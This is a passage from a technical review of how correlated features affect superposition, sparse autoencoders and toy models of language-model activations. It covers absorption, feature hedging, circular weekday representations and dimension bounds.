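Rare events also have little effect on pairwise averages. Nalagatla and colleagues detect a concept by checking whether certain coordinates have certain signs. In the residual streams of the four models, the median concept they found without labels used between 44 and 181 coordinates. If a concept occurs on one token in a thousand and makes all its coordinates positive, and their signs are otherwise random, any two of these coordinates have a correlation of only 0.001, even though they always agree when the concept is present. The researchers accordingly claim only "functional" independence, meaning that one can read the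 coordinates separately without losing much. A small neural network that could combine coordinates improved detection by at most 0.0053 over a count of matching signs.

### Small correlations among many neurons

These measurements concern the residual stream. In a feed-forward layer there are usually more units, which gives weak correlations more room to add up. Consider 3,072 neurons, as in a layer of T5-Base, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.05 between every pair. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix give the variance along its principal directions. The largest is

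1 + 3,071 × 0.05 = 154.6

which is 5% of the total variance of 3,072. If the neurons were independent, every direction would carry 0.03%.

Correlations between neurons would have just as large an effect on how much the number of active neurons varies from token to token. Suppose each neuron fires on 3% of tokens and an average of 92 are active at once. If the neurons fire independently, the standard deviation of the number active is about 9. If the on-off states of every pair have a correlation of 0.05, it is 118. Some tokens would then activate several hundred neurons, and many would activate almost none.

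Real correlations have both signs, so they need not produce one dominant direction. They can still reduce the number of directions in which the activations vary. If qᵢ is the share of the variance along principal direction i, one measure of this number is 1/Σqᵢ². For D neurons of equal variance it equals

D / (1 + (D − 1)r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation. For D = 3,072 and r = 0.05 the result is 354, whatever the signs of the correlations.

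Measured covariance spectra are far from flat. The team that plotted GPT-2's nearly Gaussian histograms also computed the covariance matrix of GPT2-small's residual stream over about 10,000 random sequences, and its eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank. For example, if the variance were exactly proportional to 1/rank, the ten largest of the 768 directions would carry 41% of the variance, compared with 1.3% if all were equal. But a covariance spectrum depends on the scales of the coordinates as well as their correlations. Independent coordinates whose variances followed a power law would have the same spectrum, so one has to standardise the coordinates first to isolate their dependence.

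Szatkowski and colleagues computed the effective rank of the activations in feed-forward layers. They took the singular values of a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron, divided each by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and computed exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the same formula that gives an autoencoder's number of effective features. They averaged the effective rank over batches and layers, then divided it by the number of neurons. This ratio fell as models grew in both the Gemma and Llama families, and the same was true for the inputs and the gates.

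This measure is not very sensitive to a single shared direction. In the example with a common correlation of 0.05, the effective rank is still about 3,050 out of 3,072, so a large fall would require correlations that spread over many directions. The normalised rank could also decline with model size even if all the neurons were independent, because the rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of rows, here the number of tokens in a batch. With 2,048 tokens, the normalised rank could be at most 30% for Gemma 3 1B, which has 6,912 neurons per layer, and at most 10% for Gemma 3 27B, which has 21,504.

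*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) varies the width of the feed-forward layer from one to eight times the width of the residual stream, in Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters. The effective dimension of the activations grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The number of strong directions stops growing early, and beyond roughly three or four times the residual stream's width, additional neurons mostly add weak directions. This fits the idea that neurons in wide layers are partly redundant.

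A low effective rank does not show that activity is sparse, though. Independent neurons with mean zero and equal variance have full rank in a large sample whether they are active on 3% of tokens or on all of them. Szatkowski and colleagues measured about the same effective rank for gates as for gated products, although models tolerate removing far fewer gate values.

### Why language makes features dependent

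The properties of a text are not independent. Words such as "goal" and "penalty" often appear together in football reports, and a plural subject makes a plural verb more likely. Any mention of a golden retriever is also a mention of a dog, and a token that names Monday cannot also name Tuesday.

For two features that are either on or off, the usual correlation coefficient is

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

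where p_A and p_B are the shares of tokens on which A and B are active, and p_AB is the share on which both are. The table works out four cases.

| Relation between A and B | A active | B active | Both active | Relative to independence | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | Same | 0 |
| Both occur only in the same 5% of text, independently within it | 1% | 1% | 0.2% | 20 times as often | 0.19 |
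| B implies A | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 times as often | 0.31 |
| Never together | 1% | 1% | 0% | Never | −0.01 |

When two features are rare, φ between them is close to zero even if they never occur together. Word identity is an extreme case. Each position holds exactly one word from the vocabulary, so the words as a group are very strongly dependent. Yet with 50,000 equally common words, φ for any two of them is −0.00002.

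Text itself has this structure. The team that studied GPT-2's spectra also counted tokens in 100,000 sequences of text resembling training data and found a clear power law in the covariance between tokens. They suggested that the spectrum of a model's activations reflects that of its data, although the exponents of the two power laws differ. A random network would probably show some of this dependence too, because its inputs have it.

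### Latents that fire together

Sparse autoencoders provide candidate features whose co-occurrence can be counted. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents by how often they fire in the same documents, then tested whether latents in the same group have similar directions. At a coarse enough scale they do, far more than random directions would. The paper calls these regions lobes. The latents' directions are also unevenly spread overall. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers.

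Latents that fire in the same document don't necessarily fire on the same token, and they interfere only when they do. For example, a latent for "goal" and a latent for "penalty" can both fire in every football report without ever firing on the same token. The result therefore shows that latents group by topic, but not how many related latents a single token activates.

At a smaller scale, *The Geometry of Concepts* reports sets of four latents that form parallelograms or trapezoids, as the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen" suggests. But the first search turned up mostly noise, and a closer look at word pairs in Gemma-2-2B showed that candidate quadruplets are typically far from either shape.

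Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined clusters of latents that occur together and found that some of these latents work jointly. A latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" combine in different proportions as the text moves from "many of" to "almost all of". In other clusters, each latent corresponds to one meaning of a word, and several are active when the meaning is ambiguous. For example, "how" has different meanings in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is". Someone who interpreted these latents one at a time would miss what the mixture represents. The researchers conclude that one cannot always treat latents as independent, especially in small autoencoders.

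Counting pairs cannot distinguish a direct link from a shared cause. If "goal" and "penalty" are related only through football, they become independent once we know that the text is about football. *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs* tries to separate these cases by predicting each latent from all the others, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It links two latents only if one still helps predict the other after accounting for the rest. Such a graph would describe hierarchy and topic better than a table of correlations if its links are stable across datasets.

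### Features with more than one dimension

Some dependence may be a sign that two coordinates belong to a single feature. Suppose that a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If all days are equally common, the two coordinates are uncorrelated. But their mutual information is 1.95 bits out of a possible 2.81, because the first coordinate narrows the day down to at most two candidates. No rotation of the axes makes the coordinates independent, so describing them as two separate features would be misleading.

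*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) searches for features of this kind, which it calls irreducible. Roughly, a feature is irreducible if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Using a test based on sparse autoencoders, the paper finds circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Saturday.

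A plot of weekday names would look the same whether the model had a single two-dimensional feature or seven separate, mutually exclusive features that happened to sit in a ring. Checking whether positions between the days mean anything helps tell these apart. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that the circles represent time as continuous, which favours a single two-dimensional feature.

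*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the evidence for positions between the days. The researchers collected 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday, then replaced the last word of each with all seven days. If the context moves a day around the ring, the seven versions should shift in different directions along the circle, whereas if it adds the same vector to every day, they should shift in parallel. Either process can leave a representation between two days, so a plot of ordinary text can't show which one occurred.

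Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, plotted activations from layer 8 of Mistral-7B without using an autoencoder and again found rings for days and months. They first subtracted the average for each sentence, which would remove any shift that a context adds equally to all the days. Moving an activation around a ring changed the model's calendar predictions. This is good evidence that the model uses the arrangement, whether or not activations normally fall between the days.

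### Splitting and absorption

Correlations between latents may come from the way autoencoders are trained. Each latent has one direction, so an autoencoder has to divide a two-dimensional feature among several latents, which is a form of feature splitting. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activity.

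They also prove a bound on how many latents a feature needs. If a feature fills part of a d-dimensional space, has size t, and may use at most k latents at a time, with k smaller than d, then reconstructing it to within an error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on ε. For a full circle and one active latent at a time, evenly spaced directions leave a worst error of t·sin(π/N). Keeping this below 10% takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. The bound assumes that the feature takes a continuous range of values. Seven fixed weekdays need only seven latents, so how badly an autoencoder must split the week depends on whether the model uses the positions in between.

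Splitting can occur even when a few latents would be enough. Some autoencoders, like sparse coding, penalise the sum of their coefficients. This penalty is lower when one latent points straight at a vector than when two combine to represent it, so adding latents between the existing ones reduces it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for that penalty, but not for designs such as TopK. Once latents are added, a vector between two neighbouring latents can activate both, so latents that represent only one feature become correlated.

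Absorption has the opposite effect. It occurs when a general latent is inactive on tokens where a more specific one is active. Suppose that "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions, and that every retriever token contains both with strength 1. Representing such a token with a separate latent for each feature takes coefficients that sum to 2. If the retriever latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the token by itself with a coefficient of 1.41, and the dog latent can be inactive. With "dog" on 1% of tokens and "golden retriever" on 0.1%, the features have a φ of 0.31, but after absorption the latents have a φ of about −0.003, which doesn't show that "golden retriever" only ever occurs with "dog".

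The correlation between two latents can be higher or lower than the correlation between the features behind them. Dalili and Mahdavi's autoencoder gives each unit several directions instead of one. It reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In GPT-2, it also predicted the members of concept families more accurately from a few coordinates, but reconstructed activations less accurately.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) shows that the training objective directly affects co-occurrence. It adds a penalty intended to discourage latents that can be broken down into simpler ones. In GPT-2 large, this reduced the co-occurrence of latents, measured by φ, while the average number of active latents stayed at 64. The latents' descriptions also scored better. A version with the same architecture but no penalty showed no systematic reduction, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

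At least some of the usual co-occurrence therefore depends on the choice of objective. It isn't necessarily all an artefact, because an objective that discourages co-occurrence could hide real dependence, much as absorption does. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, so some of the lost co-occurrence may have reflected structure in the activations.

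## What toy models predict when their assumptions are relaxed

The standard toy model assumes that features are rare, independent and equally common. In language, features are not independent or equally common, and the assumption that they are rare may hold only partly. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time helps to show which predictions depend on each.

### What sparsity buys

Suppose that n features have random directions of length 1 in m dimensions. As in the standard toy model, each feature is independently active with probability p and then uniform between 0 and 1. To read feature i from the stored vector h, take the dot product of h with the feature's direction:

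Wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)

The sum on the right is the interference. Two random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, and xⱼ² has a mean of p/3. Since overlaps are as often negative as positive, the products of different terms cancel on average, which leaves

mean squared interference ≈ np/(3m)

With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.06 at p = 0.001 and 0.58 at p = 0.1. An active feature has an average value of 0.5, so it stands out clearly in the first case but is hard to distinguish from the noise in the second. With m fixed, the error depends only on the average number of active features, np, so a million features with p = 0.00001 would produce the same typical error as 10,000 with p = 0.001.

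But rare features are also easy to guess. Always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of p/3, which is smaller than the interference by a factor of n/m. In this example, reading the vector directly gives ten times as much error as ignoring it, whatever the value of p. This agrees with the linear version of the toy model, which never represents more features than it has dimensions.

Sparsity helps only when combined with a threshold. At p = 0.001, a threshold of 0.3 is about five times the typical error, so it removes nearly all the interference on inactive features, while 70% of active features still exceed it. At p = 0.1, a threshold five times the typical error would be 2.9, which is larger than any feature's value can be.

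Shi and colleagues review a related model with a quadratic loss, in which the condition for features to share dimensions depends on kurtosis. If features are independent with mean zero and equal variance, a kurtosis above 3 allows those of intermediate importance to share dimensions, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is active with probability p and Gaussian when active has a kurtosis of 3/p, so by this criterion any sparsity allows some sharing.

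### Features that fire in blocks

If the 10,000 features instead form 200 blocks of 50, and all the features in a block fire together, each feature is still active on one input in a thousand, and the average number active is still 10. But the variance of that number rises from 10 to 500, and about 82% of inputs have no active features.

| Active blocks | Share of inputs | Active features | Typical error on an inactive feature |
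|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 16.4% | 50 | 0.13 |
| Two or more | 1.8% | 100 or more | 0.18 or more |

The mean squared interference over all inputs is unchanged, because the overlaps still cancel on average, but the extremes change. At a threshold of 0.3, independent features produce about one false reading in every ten inputs, while a single input with one active block produces about 100 false readings.

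Correlation can also make an efficient arrangement useless. Shi and colleagues describe three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. A ReLU recovers each feature perfectly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.001, all three are active on one input in a billion when they are independent, but on one in a thousand when they belong to the same block.

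The feature directions in a trained model need not be random, so Elhage and colleagues tested which directions a model learns when sets of features are correlated or anticorrelated. In each correlated set, a single random draw determines whether all the features are zero or all are active, but each active feature gets its own value. In each anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

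The models tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions. With less room, they put these features side by side, so that the interference between them was positive. With less room still, they merged them into a single direction representing their sum. Anticorrelated features tended to interfere with each other, usually negatively, which causes little error if they never occur together.

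The earlier example of two features that share a single number shows why merging can win. Each feature equals 1 on a share p of inputs and otherwise 0. Let c be the probability that one is active given that the other is. There are three simple codes, with these expected squared errors:

- Storing one feature and ignoring the other costs p.
- Storing the features in opposite directions costs 2pc.
- Storing their sum costs p(1 − c), since each reading is ½ when only one feature is active.

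Opposite directions are best when c is below 1/3, and merging is best above that. The rate p multiplies all three errors, so it doesn't affect the choice for a given c. If the features are independent, c equals p, so being rare is enough to make opposite directions best. But two features that each occur on one token in a million and usually occur together are better merged.

In a larger model, Elhage and colleagues found that the features within each correlated set were nearly orthogonal, even though the model as a whole was in superposition. This arrangement keeps features that are active together from interfering with each other, but they can still interfere with inactive features in other sets. If the same is true of language models, simple methods such as principal component analysis might work well on text about one subject.

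Correlations between features also make different models more alike. Elhage and colleagues noted that if superposition grouped features at random, polysemantic neurons could be detected by checking whether they recur in another model, but that correlations would make this test unreliable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between feature directions in small classifiers trained from different random seeds, with ten seeds per condition. The average correlation between two models' angles was 0.17 to 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 when features were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they were all correlated. A neuron that mixes several features could therefore recur in separately trained models, which weakens the case for treating GPT-2's universal neurons as monosemantic.

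### Interference that helps

In the block example, interference is noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also carry useful information. If a model stores two features that are always equal in a single dimension, each with weight 1/√2, half of each feature's reading comes from the feature itself and the other half is interference from the other feature. More generally, if the data vary in no more than m directions, a linear model with m dimensions can reconstruct every feature exactly, however many features there are, with interference supplying what each feature's own direction leaves out.

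Prieto and colleagues tested this on realistic correlations by replacing the artificial features with the 10,000 most common words in a collection of encyclopedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". Each input records which words appear in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network is the standard toy model without importance weights.

The words associated with the Beatles show both kinds of interference. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when each appeared alone, yet it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal for it.

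The prediction that networks store more features than they have dimensions still holds in this setting. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if it scored at least 0.5, where 1 is perfect. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most common words, and only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073. The total of 4,595 is almost six words per dimension. However, the threshold is lenient, and more than half of the vocabulary falls into neither group.

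One limitation is that the correlations are between words that share a long passage, and these need not be relevant to the same token. The same is true of latents that fire in the same document. Prieto and colleagues also assume that the words are features, and they describe their setting as intentionally simple.

### Polytopes, clusters and circles

With identical, independent features, Elhage and colleagues found strikingly regular shapes, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

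Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1. In an antipodal pair D is 1/2, in a triangle 2/3, in a tetrahedron 3/4 and in a pentagon 2/5. In the trained models, features clustered at these fractions instead of spreading evenly between them.

The shapes that features form can change even when the features are uncorrelated. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon suddenly changed into two antipodal pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature. According to Shi and colleagues, the model with a quadratic loss can form one large block of overlapping features where the ReLU model forms many small polytopes.

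Features form clusters and circles when their correlations are realistic. In the word model with 200 dimensions, words formed groups such as names, verbs and sports. The groups faded at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Keeping d features readable by filtering out interference requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared directions requires only m.

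The directions for the months formed a circle, because each month occurs most often with its neighbours. A linear decoder recovered the months with a score of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. "Christmas" lay near the winter months, so "December" helped reconstruct it.

The arrangement of features also depends on how many dimensions the model has. In a test with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, the ReLU model reproduced the ring when it had fewer than six dimensions, formed antipodal pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each feature its own dimension when it had twelve. Regular polytopes are therefore a poor prediction for a language model's features in general, though antipodal pairs remain plausible for features that rarely occur together.

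*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, caused by a lack of space, from structural interference, caused by features being related. It argues that treating features as independent directions loses the information in their arrangement.

But a circle can also arise without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, with every pair appearing only once. The network learned a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with a score of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions that encode coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues propose telling these cases apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the features occur together. This check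 can't settle the dispute over the days of the week, because they may well be both correlated in text and useful for calendar arithmetic.

### Sudden changes

Elhage and colleagues also found that features enter superposition abruptly. They trained models to represent two features in one dimension, varying the second feature's importance and the sparsity of both. The models switched sharply between ignoring the second feature, representing both features, and representing only the second. The three-code calculation suggests an explanation. The best code is the one with the lowest error, so as the statistics change, the best code can switch from one arrangement to a quite different one.

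Correlation moves these switching points but doesn't necessarily make the switches gradual. A large model, however, has many features with different frequencies and correlations, so they may switch at different points. As Prieto and colleagues widened their word model, the months became almost orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. So individual features may still change abruptly while the network as a whole changes gradually. None of these experiments shows that such jumps occur in a language model.

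### Unequal frequencies

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, relaxed the assumption that features are equally frequent but kept the assumption that they occur independently. In many of their experiments, the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, a power law like the one that word frequencies follow. If α = 1 and an average of one out of 1,000 features is active per input, the most common feature appears on 13% of inputs and the rarest on 0.013%. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. To make superposition strong, they used negative weight decay, which pushes feature directions towards length 1.

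Under weak superposition, the model represents the most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If m features each get their own dimension and feature frequency falls with rank as a power law with exponent α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the number of dimensions reduces the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, the loss falls roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the dimensions halves it. When α is large, the loss falls faster because the rare features with large overlaps account for most of the error.

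The 1/m rule and the interference formula both come from the fact that the squared overlap between random directions averages 1/m. Storing more features than dimensions therefore does not require the features to be equally frequent. The lengths of the directions also cluster near 0 and 1, so most features are either clearly represented or clearly ignored. This is some further evidence for abrupt changes.

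Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and that their losses fit the 1/m rule. Shi and colleagues regard this as an empirical connection whose mechanism is not yet established. The fit is also little evidence of whether features are independent. In the block example, correlated and independent features had the same mean squared interference, so both would produce the 1/m rule.

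Weight decay reduces superposition in Liu and colleagues' study but encourages a particular form of it in Prieto and colleagues' study, probably because the data differ. If features are independent, the easiest way to reduce the weights is to drop some of them, but if features are correlated, the model can keep many of them along shared directions.

### How many dimensions are enough

Theorists have derived bounds on how many dimensions a network needs to keep its features readable. The bounds differ because they cover different sets of active features. In the table, n is the total number of features and k is the largest number active at once.

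| How the features are read | Dimensions that suffice, up to constants | Active sets covered |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n | Every possible set of k |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) | Every possible set of k |
| One linear map, with random directions | k log n | A set fixed in advance, with high probability |

The first two rows are the worst-case results mentioned earlier from the survey by Shi and colleagues. The third comes from Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. Without other noise, Vompa's condition for keeping every reading within ε of the true value, with a failure probability of at most δ, is

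m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With 10,000 features, 10 of them active, an error limit of 0.3 and a 1% chance of failure, about 3,200 dimensions are enough. If 50 features are active, as when one block fires, the condition requires about 16,000. With that many, every feature could have its own dimension, so the guarantee is useless. The condition is conservative, but it has to cover the inputs with the most active features, so using the average number would be misleading.

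Neither assumption about active sets fits language well. The worst case includes combinations that no text would contain. Vompa's result allows any set, but it assumes that the feature directions are random and independent. In the word model, training gave similar directions to words that occur together. This helps with familiar combinations, but Vompa points out that it may interfere with unusual ones, such as "Christmas in July".

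These bounds apply to reading stored features, but a feed-forward layer also computes new ones. Shi and colleagues cite a result that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions, a network of fixed depth with m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. Storing d such outputs takes only on the order of log d dimensions. A model could therefore run out of capacity to compute features long before it runs out of space to store them.

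### Autoencoders that merge related features

Toy models also encouraged the hope that sparse autoencoders could recover a network's features. Correlations between features make this harder when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examined the simplest case, an autoencoder with one latent and data with two features in orthogonal directions. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the latent also included some of the second feature's direction. When the features tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of that direction.

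Training makes the latent mix the two features because the mixture lowers reconstruction error, although the first feature's own direction would be easier to interpret. Suppose that the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever it appears, for an average squared error of 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07.

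A sparsity penalty stops a latent from mixing two features only in some cases. When the features had a mild positive correlation, a strong enough penalty prevented mixing, because mixing made the latent also fire when only the second feature was present, which increased the penalty. It did not help when the second feature always implied the first, or when the features tended to exclude each other, because mixing then didn't make the latent fire more often. An autoencoder with two latents recovered both features in the mildly correlated and anticorrelated cases, but when one feature implies the other, a wider autoencoder tends towards absorption.

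To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had been partly representing a feature that lacked its own latent, it should move once a new latent represents that feature. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, beyond what random directions would give. This excess movement was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero with 65,536. Autoencoders using BatchTopK also showed more hedging than those using the older sparsity penalty.

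So correlation alone does not prevent an autoencoder from recovering features if it has enough latents, but real autoencoders probably never have enough. It is also unclear when merging is a mistake. If a language model itself stores two features only as their sum, as the toy models with too little room do, a merged latent describes the model correctly. One could tell this apart from hedging only by examining how the model uses the features.

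### What a toy model is for

A defender of toy models can answer that the models need only isolate a mechanism. Elhage and colleagues set out to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and one clear example is enough for that. They warned that it was very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks. Liu and colleagues defend their own model similarly. It has no transformer layers and doesn't predict the next token, but it has more features than dimensions and unequal feature frequencies, the two properties they consider essential.

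Another argument for toy models is that they have produced results. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as an exemplary case of scientific progress, because researchers started with a hypothesis, confirmed it in a toy setting and scaled it into a practical tool.

Toy models can also help explain findings in real models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. In six language models, steering worked better when activations from examples with and without the desired behaviour were well separated. To find out why, they built artificial activations from known features. In these, separation correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector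 matched the true feature direction, but only at −0.33 with the number of other active features. This supports the explanation that steering works when the vector points close to the feature's true direction.

The usual objection is that a mechanism seen under one set of statistics may work differently under another. The word model supports this objection, because interference that would otherwise be an error becomes part of the signal when features are correlated. The same concern applies to the steering experiment, where a random selection of other features was active each time. In real examples, the desired behaviour might regularly occur with a certain tone or topic, which would consistently bias the steering vector towards that tone or topic.

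How much realism a toy model needs depends on its purpose. Independent features are enough to show that superposition is possible. For developing a method to find features, the artificial data should resemble real activations. Otherwise, if the method fails on a language model, nobody will know which assumption caused the failure. The most demanding purpose is Greenspan and colleagues' goal of guaranteeing limits on the influence of whatever an interpretation leaves out. Such limits depend on the rare inputs where many features are active together, and a model with independent features can estimate average interference correctly but badly underestimate interference on those inputs.
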